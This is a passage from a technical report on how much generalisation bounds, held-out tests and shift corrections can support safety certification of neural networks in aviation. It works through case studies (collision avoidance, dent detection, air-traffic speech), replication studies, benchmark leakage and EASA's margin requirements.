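The measured gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. Most of the values below 2.3 are not real guarantees either. The formula based on the size of the weights omits constants and logarithmic factors. The formula for gradient descent assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it bounds only the average gap over data sets. McAllester's formula is for losses between 0 and 1, where the gap can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 1.2 is vacuous.

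The uniform stability value of 11 comes from assuming that β is 0.2. The allowance is 8√((2β + 1/n) · ln(8/δ)), which is below 1 only if β is below about 0.0015.

The bounds were also a poor guide to design. Before training, most of them favoured networks with few weights, and Galibert and colleagues concluded that using the bounds would mean choosing the smallest fully connected network. When they tuned the networks on validation data, they preferred a fully connected network with over six times as many weights and, among the convolutional networks, the largest.

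### A network redesigned to shrink its bound

The researchers then built a convolutional network with 424,810 weights. They describe this as a reduction from 8.3 million, but they compare its values with those of a network with 1.5 million.

| After training | Reference network | Redesigned network |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, Cantoni's form | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| PAC-Bayes, McAllester's form | 1.8 | 1.3 |
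| Stability of gradient descent | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Training loss | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Test loss | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Test accuracy | 91% | 89% |

The redesign improved every bound in the table and narrowed the measured gap from 0.09 to 0.05, but the network performed worse. Galibert and colleagues call this a compromise between performance and statistical guarantee.

The team adds Cantoni's 0.8 to a training loss of about 0.2 and concludes that the true loss is below 1. This means the network gives the right class an average probability of at least e⁻¹, or 37%. However, the bound is vacuous as a limit on the error rate. When the network chooses a wrong class, the right one has a probability of at most ½, so each error has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An average loss of 1 therefore allows an error rate of up to 1/ln 2, or 144%. The 10,000 test images give a much tighter limit of 11.5% at 95% confidence.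 Even if the team had used them to choose among 1,000 networks, the limit would stay below 12.5%.

The value of 0.8 is itself doubtful. For a loss of at most C, Cantoni's allowance is

λC²/8n + (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ))/λ,

where the developers fix λ in advance. The best possible λ gives C · √((KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ))/2n), which is almost exactly C times McAllester's allowance for the same divergence. If McAllester's is 1.3 and Cantoni's is 0.8, C can be no more than about 0.6. But the network gets 11% of test images wrong, and each of those has a loss of at least 0.69.

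The researchers also enlarged the training set with slightly rotated and shifted copies of the images. The test loss was lowest with 100,000 training images, of which 40,000 were copies, and rose as they added more copies, up to a million images in all. A developer who counted every copy as an example would have calculated smaller and smaller allowances as the network got worse. Copies can't be counted this way because the theorems apply only to independent draws.

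### Small values for one aviation task

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. The standard version looks up its advice in a table of about 600 million entries. To save storage, researchers have replaced the table with 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. The system picks a network according to its previous advice and the time until the drone and the intruding aircraft reach the same height. The network uses the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, to score five options: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

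The damage detector has about 7 million weights and the speech recogniser about 310 million. The table shows the allowances that Galibert and colleagues calculated for all three tasks, before and after training. Some of their printed values for speech, such as "4.107", have evidently lost their superscripts, so the table shows them with powers of ten.

| Basis of the bound | Collision avoidance | Dents | Speech |
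|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.9, then 0.1 | 219,999, then 4,642 | 810, then 7 |
| PAC-Bayes, Cantoni's form | 1.2, then 0.014 | 2,250, then 52 | 4 · 10⁷, then 2,255 |
| PAC-Bayes, McAllester's form | 0.11, then 0.06 | 28,372, then 15 | 10⁶, then 90 |
| PAC-Bayes, Tolstikhin and Seldin's form | 0.02, then 0.008 | 1,609,964, then 468 | 3 · 10⁹, then 16,425 |

After training, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound is roughly twice the square of McAllester's, so it is smaller for collision avoidance and much larger for the other tasks.

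The project concluded from these results that bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The first part of this conclusion is too favourable to the bounds. The researchers calculated all nine for one of the collision-avoidance networks, and five were still between 1.6 and 3.6 after training. (One of the five was the bound based on the size of the weights, which is 2.2 there but 0.1 in the comparison above.) The precise values came from the three PAC-Bayes formulas and from the gradient-descent formula, whose assumption of a convex loss fails here too. The researchers also applied the PAC-Bayes formulas, which hold for randomised networks, to ordinary trained ones, an approach they call naive.

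Depth does not explain the difference either, since the collision-avoidance networks have more layers than the redesigned FashionMNIST network, whose bounds were useless. But they have far more training data for their size. Each was trained on over 13 million entries, or about 1,000 for every weight. The FashionMNIST network had one image for every seven weights, the dent detector one for about every 1,900, and the speech recogniser one recording for about every 57,000.

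With 1,000 independent examples per weight, even the crudest bound, which counts all possible settings of the weights, is useful. For 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, it gives an allowance of about 10 percentage points for yes-or-no errors. However, the project's only small networks also had the most data, so the trial can't show how a small network with little data would fare.

### Does a lookup table need a statistical bound?

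The collision-avoidance networks have to reproduce an existing table. The MLEAP Consortium describes this as a case where the complete operational design domain is known, and judges the networks by how well they compress the table.

Developers don't need a statistical bound for that purpose, because they can run the networks on all 600 million entries. This requires about 8 trillion multiplications, which should take a desktop computer minutes. They then know exactly how many answers are wrong and where each one is, with no confidence parameter. If entries for common encounters matter more, developers can give them more weight.

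The bound also assumes that the data were drawn at random, but the table's entries are points on a regular grid, each listed once. They are not a random sample of encounters between aircraft, so it is unclear what "95% of data sets" would refer to.

The same difficulty arose when the researchers tried to correct an imbalance in the table. The recommended action in most entries is to do nothing, so they trained one network with extra interpolated examples of the other four options. This changed the data distribution, but the PAC-Bayes values stayed the same to the last printed digit. A bound for the new distribution would not apply to the original one.

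A network with a small average error can still give bad advice. Galibert and colleagues point out that the scores of two options can differ by only 1%, so a small error can change the advice. In their simulation, one network recommended a sharp turn for some distant intruders where the table recommends a gentle one. They also cite a case in which a network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before a near-collision. The intruder's direction had passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

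According to EASA (2024), in slides from the project's closing conference, the controller must operate over the ranges that the tables cover, so the assessment also has to cover the points between grid points. If the developers agree on a rule for interpolating the table, they can draw new encounters at random and label them with very little computation. With 100,000 of these, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and true error rates to 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Because each network has only five inputs, formal methods can also check some properties over whole ranges, which random tests can't do. A bound from the training data was easiest to get for this task, but it was of little use here.

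### Dents and lightning strikes

A bound would have been more useful for the damage detector. The researchers started from YOLOv5, a general-purpose network for finding objects in pictures, and adapted it with 3,659 images showing 1,225 dents. The smallest allowance after training was 15, but McAllester's formula is for losses of at most 1. Galibert and colleagues note that YOLOv5's loss has no upper limit. They also had to treat the network's convolutional layers as fully connected before they could calculate any bounds.

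The test results were more informative. On 522 test images, the detector reached an average precision of 61.9%, a score that combines missed dents and false alarms, against a target of 95%. A newer version, YOLOv8, did better in a test on 1,044 images, where its small variant found 84.9% of 316 dents. The exact binomial upper limit on its miss rate is about 19% at 95% confidence, assuming that the dents were independent draws and that nobody used the images to choose the network. Several dents on one aircraft, photographed in the same light, would make the uncertainty larger.

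There were only 28 training images of lightning strikes. According to the final report, the small YOLOv8 reached the target because 98.9% of its detections were correct, but it found only 5 of the 13 strikes in the test. By the same calculation, it could be missing up to 83% of strikes. This guarantee is weak, but unlike an allowance of several thousand for any network of this size, it shows that an inspector should not rely on the detector.

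### Air-traffic speech

For the speech task, Airbus supplied 6,826 recordings from French airports, about five hours of audio. The researchers used 80% of them to adapt open-source transformers and kept 10% for testing. They compared the adapted models with Airbus's own recogniser, which combines a neural network with a conventional statistical model of word sequences. The target was a word error rate of at most 10%.

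After training, the bounds were between 7 and 16,425. EASA asks applicants to check an anticipated bound against the test data, and Galibert and colleagues report that these bounds passed. But almost any recogniser would pass a check against a limit of 2,255. The check also requires labelled test data, from which a team could calculate a held-out bound directly. If each recording's error rate is capped at 100%, about 683 test recordings give an allowance of 4.7 percentage points on the average error rate per recording, at 95% confidence.

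No bound could have shown that these systems met the target, since all of them missed it on the test recordings. Airbus's recogniser got 11.4% of words wrong, and the best adapted transformer got 14.8% wrong. On ATCO2, a public collection of air-traffic recordings with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents, the Airbus recogniser's error rate rose to 91%, while the adapted transformers stayed below 30%. The researchers attribute the increase partly to unfamiliar accents and recording equipment, and partly to airport and airline names that were new to the recogniser. A held-out bound computed from the French recordings would not have applied to ATCO2.

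## Do tested error rates hold on new data?

The speech recogniser's tested error rate didn't hold on new data, as its poor results on ATCO2 show. Researchers have retested many other models, and the results show how much it matters when test data aren't independent draws from the operating distribution, or when developers have used the data to shape the model.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

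By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to see whether the published accuracies still held (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that the original images came from, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They followed the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

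| Data set | Model | Accuracy on old test images | Accuracy on new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

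These drops are far larger than a held-out bound allows. The best ImageNet model had an error rate of 17.1% on the 50,000 old images and 27.8% on the new ones. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound would add only 1.3 points to the old rate at 95% confidence, even if somebody had picked the model from a million fixed candidates.

Random sampling of the new images also can't explain the difference in error between the old and new test images, because with 10,000 images it accounts for at most 2 percentage points at 99.99% confidence. Either the models had overfitted to the old test images through years of tuning, or the new images came from a different distribution.

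Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. These results are evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop in accuracy on the new images. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost more than earlier ones, and an extra point on the old images would have come with less than a point on the new ones.

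A second experiment showed how sensitive the accuracies are to the choice of images. At least ten crowd workers looked at each candidate image for ImageNet, and the researchers recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool and checked the labels in all three by hand. When they matched the selection frequencies of the original images, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they required a frequency of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points, and when they chose the images with the highest frequencies, it rose by 2.1 points.

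Recht and colleagues therefore consider shift the leading explanation but acknowledge that their data don't rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had caused a drop of about the same number of points in every model, the pattern would look the same.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that most of the ImageNet drop came from noise in the measured selection frequencies, which were based on only about ten workers per image. The Flickr pool probably contained many unclear images, and some of these got a high frequency by luck. Flickr images were therefore less clear, on average, than ImageNet images with the same measured frequency. When the researchers showed each image to 40 workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 (±1.5) of the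 11.7 points remained unexplained. Overfitting may account for some of that remainder, as may other differences between the two sets.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions make it easier to distinguish overfitting from distribution shift. The organisers normally split the test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but Kaggle uses the private part only for the final ranking. Because both parts come from the same distribution, a lower private score suggests overfitting to the public part.

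*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points, and private scores were higher about as often as they were lower. Among the top tenth of submissions, which participants had probably tuned most, the difference was at most about 1 point in the four largest competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions.

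Some overfitting probably occurred. Large differences between public and private scores were more common than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, though many submissions resembled one another, which complicates the test. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set weren't independent draws from the same distribution. In three others, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and they conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

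These results concern ordinary participants, who don't exploit their scores as the invented voting team did. The results give a certifier some reassurance, but they don't provide a bound for an applicant who has tuned on the test set.

### Leaked test data

The Kaggle participants never saw the test labels, but developers who train on internet text or images may include test examples in their training data, often without knowing it.

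*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) directly checks four public language models for leaked test items. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a test set, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if it was not in the input and the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

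When the researchers marked all leaked items as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last among the four models. But the lower average doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions could still earn credit, so it got about 97% of those right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got about 86% of the remaining questions right, compared with 91% of all questions. Either the model could solve most of these problems without a leak, or the check missed many leaks. The leak makes the original score unusable in a held-out bound, but we can't tell from these results how much too high that score is.

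The researchers also repeated a test that uses 89 familiar programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is weaker evidence of overfitting, because the changed tasks may also be harder.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven image collections for identical and nearly identical images and found overlap between training and test data in all of them. They then tested a model trained on LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images. It correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet validation images that had a near copy in LAION, and 53.5% of the others. But only 2,281 of the 50,000 validation images had a near copy, so leaving them out lowered the overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

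Overlap between training and test data can even lower a model's test score. About 1.6% of the ImageNet validation images also appear in the training set, almost always with a different label. ResNet-50 got only 30% of these right, apparently because it had memorised the training labels. Removing these images from the validation set raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%.

### Error rates in new places

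In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets in which the distribution changes for natural reasons, such as a new hospital, camera or country. In one, a model identifies land use from satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of images from Africa, although its training data included both regions.

WILDS can't show how often shift causes harm, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which performance dropped substantially. They list five others in which it didn't, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) later found no drop at unfamiliar locations in the WILDS photographs from wildlife cameras, and suggests that the large number of camera locations in the training data may have helped. The full wildlife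 data set covers 323 locations, whereas the WILDS data set on tumours, where the paper did find a drop, covers five hospitals.

In chest X-ray classification, whether performance holds at a new hospital can depend on how it is measured. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. For their convolutional network, average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. On the conditions shared with the Hanoi data, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which may reflect more accurate labels in Hanoi.

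In use, however, a network reports a condition only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. With the threshold from the first hospital, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) there, but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one patient in 121. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but nearly all their scores were below the threshold.

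Nobody can correct a model's decision threshold in advance without knowing whether its scores will rise or fall on new data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), chest X-ray models typically still detected most cases on unfamiliar data but raised more false alarms.

The ranking can also fail. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports on a group of networks that screen X-rays for tuberculosis. Their combined AUROC was 0.999 on validation images from the same collection as the training data, and 0.629 on each of two other collections. After the researchers removed possible near-duplicates and retrained the networks, gaps of 0.27 and 0.32 remained.

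### A bound that allows for shift

Let P be the distribution that produced the test data and P′ the distribution met in operation. Let R and R′ be the network's true risks under each. For any loss between 0 and 1,

R′(f) ≤ R(f) + TV(P, P′).

The total-variation distance TV(P, P′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions P and P′ give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

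The proof takes one line. If p and p′ are the probabilities of each labelled image, then

R′(f) − R(f) = Σ ℓ · (p′ − p) ≤ Σ (p′ − p) over images with p′ > p = TV(P, P′).

The inequality holds because the loss is at most 1 where p′ exceeds p and at least 0 elsewhere. Combining it with a held-out bound gives R′(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε + TV(P, P′), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The invented runway network errs on 1% of images when 2% of them show fog. At an airfield where 20% of images show fog and nothing else changes, the distance between the two distributions is 0.18, so the bound on the true risk is 19%. The actual risk is 6.3%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where the network fails on every additional foggy image.

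Even if the developers knew this network's risk under P exactly, they would have to show that the distance is below 0.01 to support a limit of 2%. Two collections of photographs normally have no image in common, so comparing them image by image gives a distance of 1, even if they come from the same distribution. Developers can get a smaller figure only by assuming which features of an image matter.

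A measured drop in accuracy gives a lower limit on the distance between the old and new distributions. If distribution shift caused the entire 11.7-point drop on ImageNet, that distance is at least about 0.12, even though Recht and colleagues tried hard to make the two distributions the same.

### Importance weighting

If developers know how the distribution will change, they can do better than add a worst-case term. They give each test image the weight w = p′/p, which is how much more common such images will be in operation. The weighted average loss under P then equals the true risk under P′:

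Σ p · (p′/p) · ℓ = Σ p′ · ℓ = R′(f).

For the foggy airfield, each image taken in fog gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and every other image gets a weight of 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82. The typical test of 10,000 images had 60 errors on images with fog and 40 on images without it. The weighted error rate is therefore (60 × 10 + 40 × 0.82)/10,000 = 6.3%, which is the correct rate for this airfield.

The estimate becomes less precise because it now depends heavily on 200 foggy images. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this lost precision, and here it falls from 10,000 to about 3,800.

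The method also needs test examples of every kind of image the network will be used on. If the test set has no images with fog, weighting the others can't make up for their absence. The correct label for a given image must also stay the same, and it may not if, for example, one hospital takes its labels from written reports and another from a panel of radiologists.

Above all, developers must know the weights. They can estimate them from unlabelled images collected in operation, but any mistake in the weights makes the estimated error rate wrong, and the held-out bound doesn't account for this. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses unlabelled data from the new distribution to adapt conformal prediction to shift. Such data may not exist before a system enters service. If the shift is unknown, developers can't calculate the total-variation term or the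 weights.

### Many frames from few flights

Even without distribution shift, a bound can fail because the test images depend on one another. Suppose developers record 200 flights and take 500 video frames from each, for a total of 100,000. Successive frames are so alike that if the network gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too.

Let ρ be the correlation between errors on two frames from the same flight, and m the number of frames per flight. If the flights are independent, the measured error rate varies as much as it would with

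n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With ρ = 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.9 ≈ 450, so 100,000 frames are worth about 220 independent ones. The table gives other values.

| Correlation ρ within a flight | Equivalent number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 16,700 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 220 |
| 1 | 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between frames from the same flight reduces the effective sample to one sixth of the number of frames. At a correlation of 0.9, recording ten times as many frames from the same flights would barely increase the effective sample, but doubling the number of flights would double it.

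Developers don't know ρ exactly, but they can get a valid bound without it by treating each flight as one example. The loss for each flight is the share of its frames that the network gets wrong. For 200 flights, Hoeffding's inequality then gives ε = 10.7 percentage points at 99% confidence, compared with 0.5 points for 100,000 independent frames.

The exact binomial limit shows the same effect. Suppose the network fails on every frame of two flights and makes no other errors, giving a measured error rate of 1%. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit of about 1.1% at 99% confidence. If the flights are the independent examples and errors always affect a whole flight, the correct limit is 4.1%.

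Flights can also depend on one another, for instance if many go to the same airfield. If the 200 flights visited only 20 airfields and the network failed at none of them, the developers could claim with 99% confidence only that it fails at no more than 21% of airfields. Even that claim holds only if they chose the airfields at random from those the system will serve.

### What developers can do

Developers can start by sampling according to the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes a method for recording the ranges and distributions of the operating parameters. If developers know from weather records that 2% of approaches take place in fog, they can collect a larger share of foggy images and weight the results so that fog still counts for 2% of the total. This gives them a more precise error rate for fog without distorting the overall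 rate.

The evidence that this keeps error rates stable is indirect. The researchers behind the ODD method applied it to one collision-avoidance system and judged it by the detail of the resulting ODD, not by the network's errors in service. The wildlife-camera result suggests that training data from many places help, but the ImageNet replication shows that a careful team with a documented procedure can still get a noticeably different distribution. In *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, Condurache argues that where conditions vary widely, developers should keep collecting data throughout the system's life, especially where it performs poorly. He reports no measurements of the effect of doing this.

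Splitting the data by flight or site has stronger support, because it removes a known error in the test. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of discarded computer hardware, 75% of test images had a near copy in the training set under a random split. None did when each group of near copies was kept on one side of the split. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found that in 41 of 128 widely used time-series data sets, the test set wasn't independent of the training set. In 17 of them, the test set contained exact copies of training examples, and in the other 24, the split handled recordings from the same source wrongly for the task. Another 65 lacked the information needed to check whether the sources were separate.

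The effect of a stricter split on measured accuracy is harder to establish. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) compared a random split of malware samples with one that trained on older samples and tested on newer ones. Accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. The split by date removed most near copies but also introduced real distribution shift, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The lower figure is more relevant for a system that must recognise future malware. If the landing network must work at airfields absent from training, developers should split its data by airfield, since a split by flight would put the same runways in both the training and test sets.

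Finally, developers can add a monitor that rejects unfamiliar or doubtful inputs during operation. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) supports this idea, since prediction errors at new hospitals increased as patients became less similar to those in the development data. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well a network's confidence identifies its mistakes. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the conditions their convolutional network reported were false alarms. When they kept only the more confident half of these reports, this fell to 42.1%. Heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the network added almost nothing to this check.

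A monitor that misses this many errors can't replace a bound, but developers can bound the error rate of the network and monitor together. To do this, they fix the monitor before the test and count an error only when the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the input. The held-out bound then applies to the distribution that produced the test data.

The monitor can also reveal shift without labels. If it rejects 1% of test images and 15% of images in service, the total-variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.14, apart from sampling error. But a rejection rate that stays at 1% doesn't show that the distance is small, because the images may have changed in a way the monitor doesn't measure.

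## How certification documents turn a bound into a performance margin

Developers who have test data from the right distribution still have to decide how far below the permitted failure rate the measured rate must be. EASA asks them to base this margin on a generalisation bound, but it does not prescribe values for ε, δ or the permitted rate.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper consists of numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", which describe evidence that EASA expects to accept. Objective LM-04 is that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Applicants do this while planning the training, and later check the anticipated bounds against the test set under Objective LM-14.

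The means of compliance for LM-04 covers both families of bound. For the complexity-based family, EASA gives a VC bound for n training examples and a VC dimension of d:

gap < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Some networks with eight layers and a million weights have a VC dimension of about 10 million. By this formula, developers would need more than 200 billion training images to limit the gap for such a network to 2.2 percentage points. EASA notes that bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it allows for the possibility of sharper bounds in future. In the meantime, it points applicants to bounds obtained during testing, citing Kawaguchi and colleagues, though it notes that these require a large test set in addition to the training set.

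EASA's definition of the generalisation gap fits only complexity-based bounds, because it uses the training error and takes the probability over training sets. Applicants who calculate ε from held-out data have to add it to the held-out error. Adding it to the training error would not give a guaranteed bound, since the network may have memorised its training images.

Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment of every AI-based system. One of its means of compliance, SA-01-8, links this assessment to the bound by "specifying margins on performance requirements". EASA illustrates the link with an example, which proceeds roughly as follows:

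1. Developers list the ways in which the component can fail and choose metrics that capture these failures.
2. They work out how each metric translates into a probability of failure.
3. They calculate generalisation bounds by either approach and use them to set margins on the metrics.
4. They recalculate the failure probabilities with the margins included.
5. They analyse how later processing, such as filtering over successive images, changes these probabilities. It usually lowers them.
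6. They look for conditions in which errors are unusually large, plan countermeasures and derive the safety requirements.

EASA describes the bounds in step 3 as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs", and asks applicants to take this averaging into account. If the margins are too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system around the network. With a held-out bound, developers can also collect more test data or use a tighter formula.

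EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation.

### Which documents are binding

As of October 2026, the EU's AI Act is the only binding law among the documents discussed here, and it doesn't require a generalisation bound. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EASA must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it drafts rules on AI.

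EASA has so far only proposed such rules. On 10 November 2025 it issued NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). EASA wants these to establish a framework that it can later extend to further areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA's summary for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 lists only the first. Neither the notice nor the concept paper creates a legal duty to subtract ε.

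EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It covers further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems. EASA still called this issue "proposed" in September, so Issue 2 is the latest completed version. The joint reports with Daedalean have less authority. Cima and colleagues state that their report is not binding advice and should create no expectations about future certification.

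SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to draft a single industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aeronautical products that use machine learning. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of June 2026, the same target given by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in mid-2027.

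EASA recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to show that software complies with the law, but DO-178C isn't itself law, and applicants may propose another way. ARP6983/ED-324 could acquire the same status if authorities recognise it, but publication alone wouldn't make it binding.

The International Organization for Standardization published a comparable document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It supplements existing vehicle safety standards with guidance on AI, including that manufacturers should support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence. It is voluntary, although a regulator or customer could require a manufacturer to follow it.

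### The margin inequality

Let p be the highest failure rate that the safety assessment permits. A generalisation bound guarantees that R ≤ R̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The developers therefore require

R̂ ≤ p − ε.

If the measured rate meets this condition, the true risk is at most p unless the bound fails. A network whose true risk exceeds p therefore passes with probability at most δ. The performance margin is ε.

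Because developers subtract ε from the permitted rate, a bound can be far from vacuous and still be useless. The learned-prior certificates on CIFAR-10, for example, bounded the error at about 17%, which was close to the test error by the standards of the field. A bound of 17% cannot show that a network meets a permitted rate of 5%. If ε is 5 points or more, even a network with no measured errors fails at that rate.

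### The exceedance rate

The most detailed scheme of this kind is proposed in a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), and has no official standing. Dalla Corte developed it with the helicopter division of Leonardo, an Italian aerospace company. His example is a landing aid for helicopter pilots. A neural network predicts how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, and conventional software uses the prediction to suggest a correction towards the runway's centre line.

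Engineers commonly judge such a network by its average error, which can hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose one network is always wrong by 5 metres, and another is exactly right in 95% of cases and wrong by 100 metres in the rest. Both have an average error of 5 metres. Dalla Corte instead counts how often the error Eᵢ exceeds a safety threshold τ:

ExR(τ) = (number of cases with |Eᵢ| > τ) / n.

He calls this the exceedance rate. With a threshold of 20 metres, it is 0% for the first network and 5% for the second. The threshold also turns each error in metres into a pass or a failure, so developers can use the exact binomial limit.

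The result depends heavily on τ. Dalla Corte requires it to be no larger than the system's operational tolerance. Developers take that tolerance from regulations if there are any, or otherwise from a comparable conventional system. If there is neither, they agree a value with the authority. One way to calculate the limit on τ is to divide the largest deviation the system can tolerate by the largest factor by which later processing can amplify the network's error. If the system can tolerate a deviation of 40 metres and later processing can double an error, τ is at most 20 metres.

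Developers who use the exact binomial limit must fix the threshold τ before the test, since otherwise they could raise it until the network passes. They can choose τ after the test if they use the ε from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, because Massart proved in 1990 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the same ε covers the exceedance rates for all thresholds at once. They can then calculate the guaranteed rate at 10, 20 and 30 metres from one test without further correction.

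Dalla Corte's limits on the measured exceedance rate depend on the most serious effect that misleading output from the network could have:

| Worst effect of misleading output | Highest measured exceedance rate |
|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε |
| Major | 5% − ε |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε |

EASA doesn't yet accept networks in the last two classes. Dalla Corte describes the values as ambitious but achievable, and he relies on monitors, fallback functions and the pilot to make the whole system safe. He chose the values by judgement instead of deriving them from the rates per flight hour that regulators set for each class. The 5% therefore needs its own justification, however carefully developers calculate ε.

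### What a tight bound is worth

For a failure with major effects, the permitted rate is 5%. Dalla Corte sets δ at 0.0001 and states the bound in both directions, as EASA does. With 10,000 independent test cases, the two-sided Hoeffding inequality gives

ε = √( ln(2/0.0001) / 20,000 ) = 0.022.

The network's measured failure rate must therefore be 2.8% or less. With the exact binomial limit, it can be up to 4.2%, because a network with a true failure rate of 5% has a probability below 0.0001 of producing 420 or fewer failures in 10,000 cases. The table shows how these values change with the size of the test.

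| Independent test cases | ε by Hoeffding | Highest passing rate, Hoeffding | Highest passing rate, exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 points | None | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.7 points | 4.3% | 4.7% |

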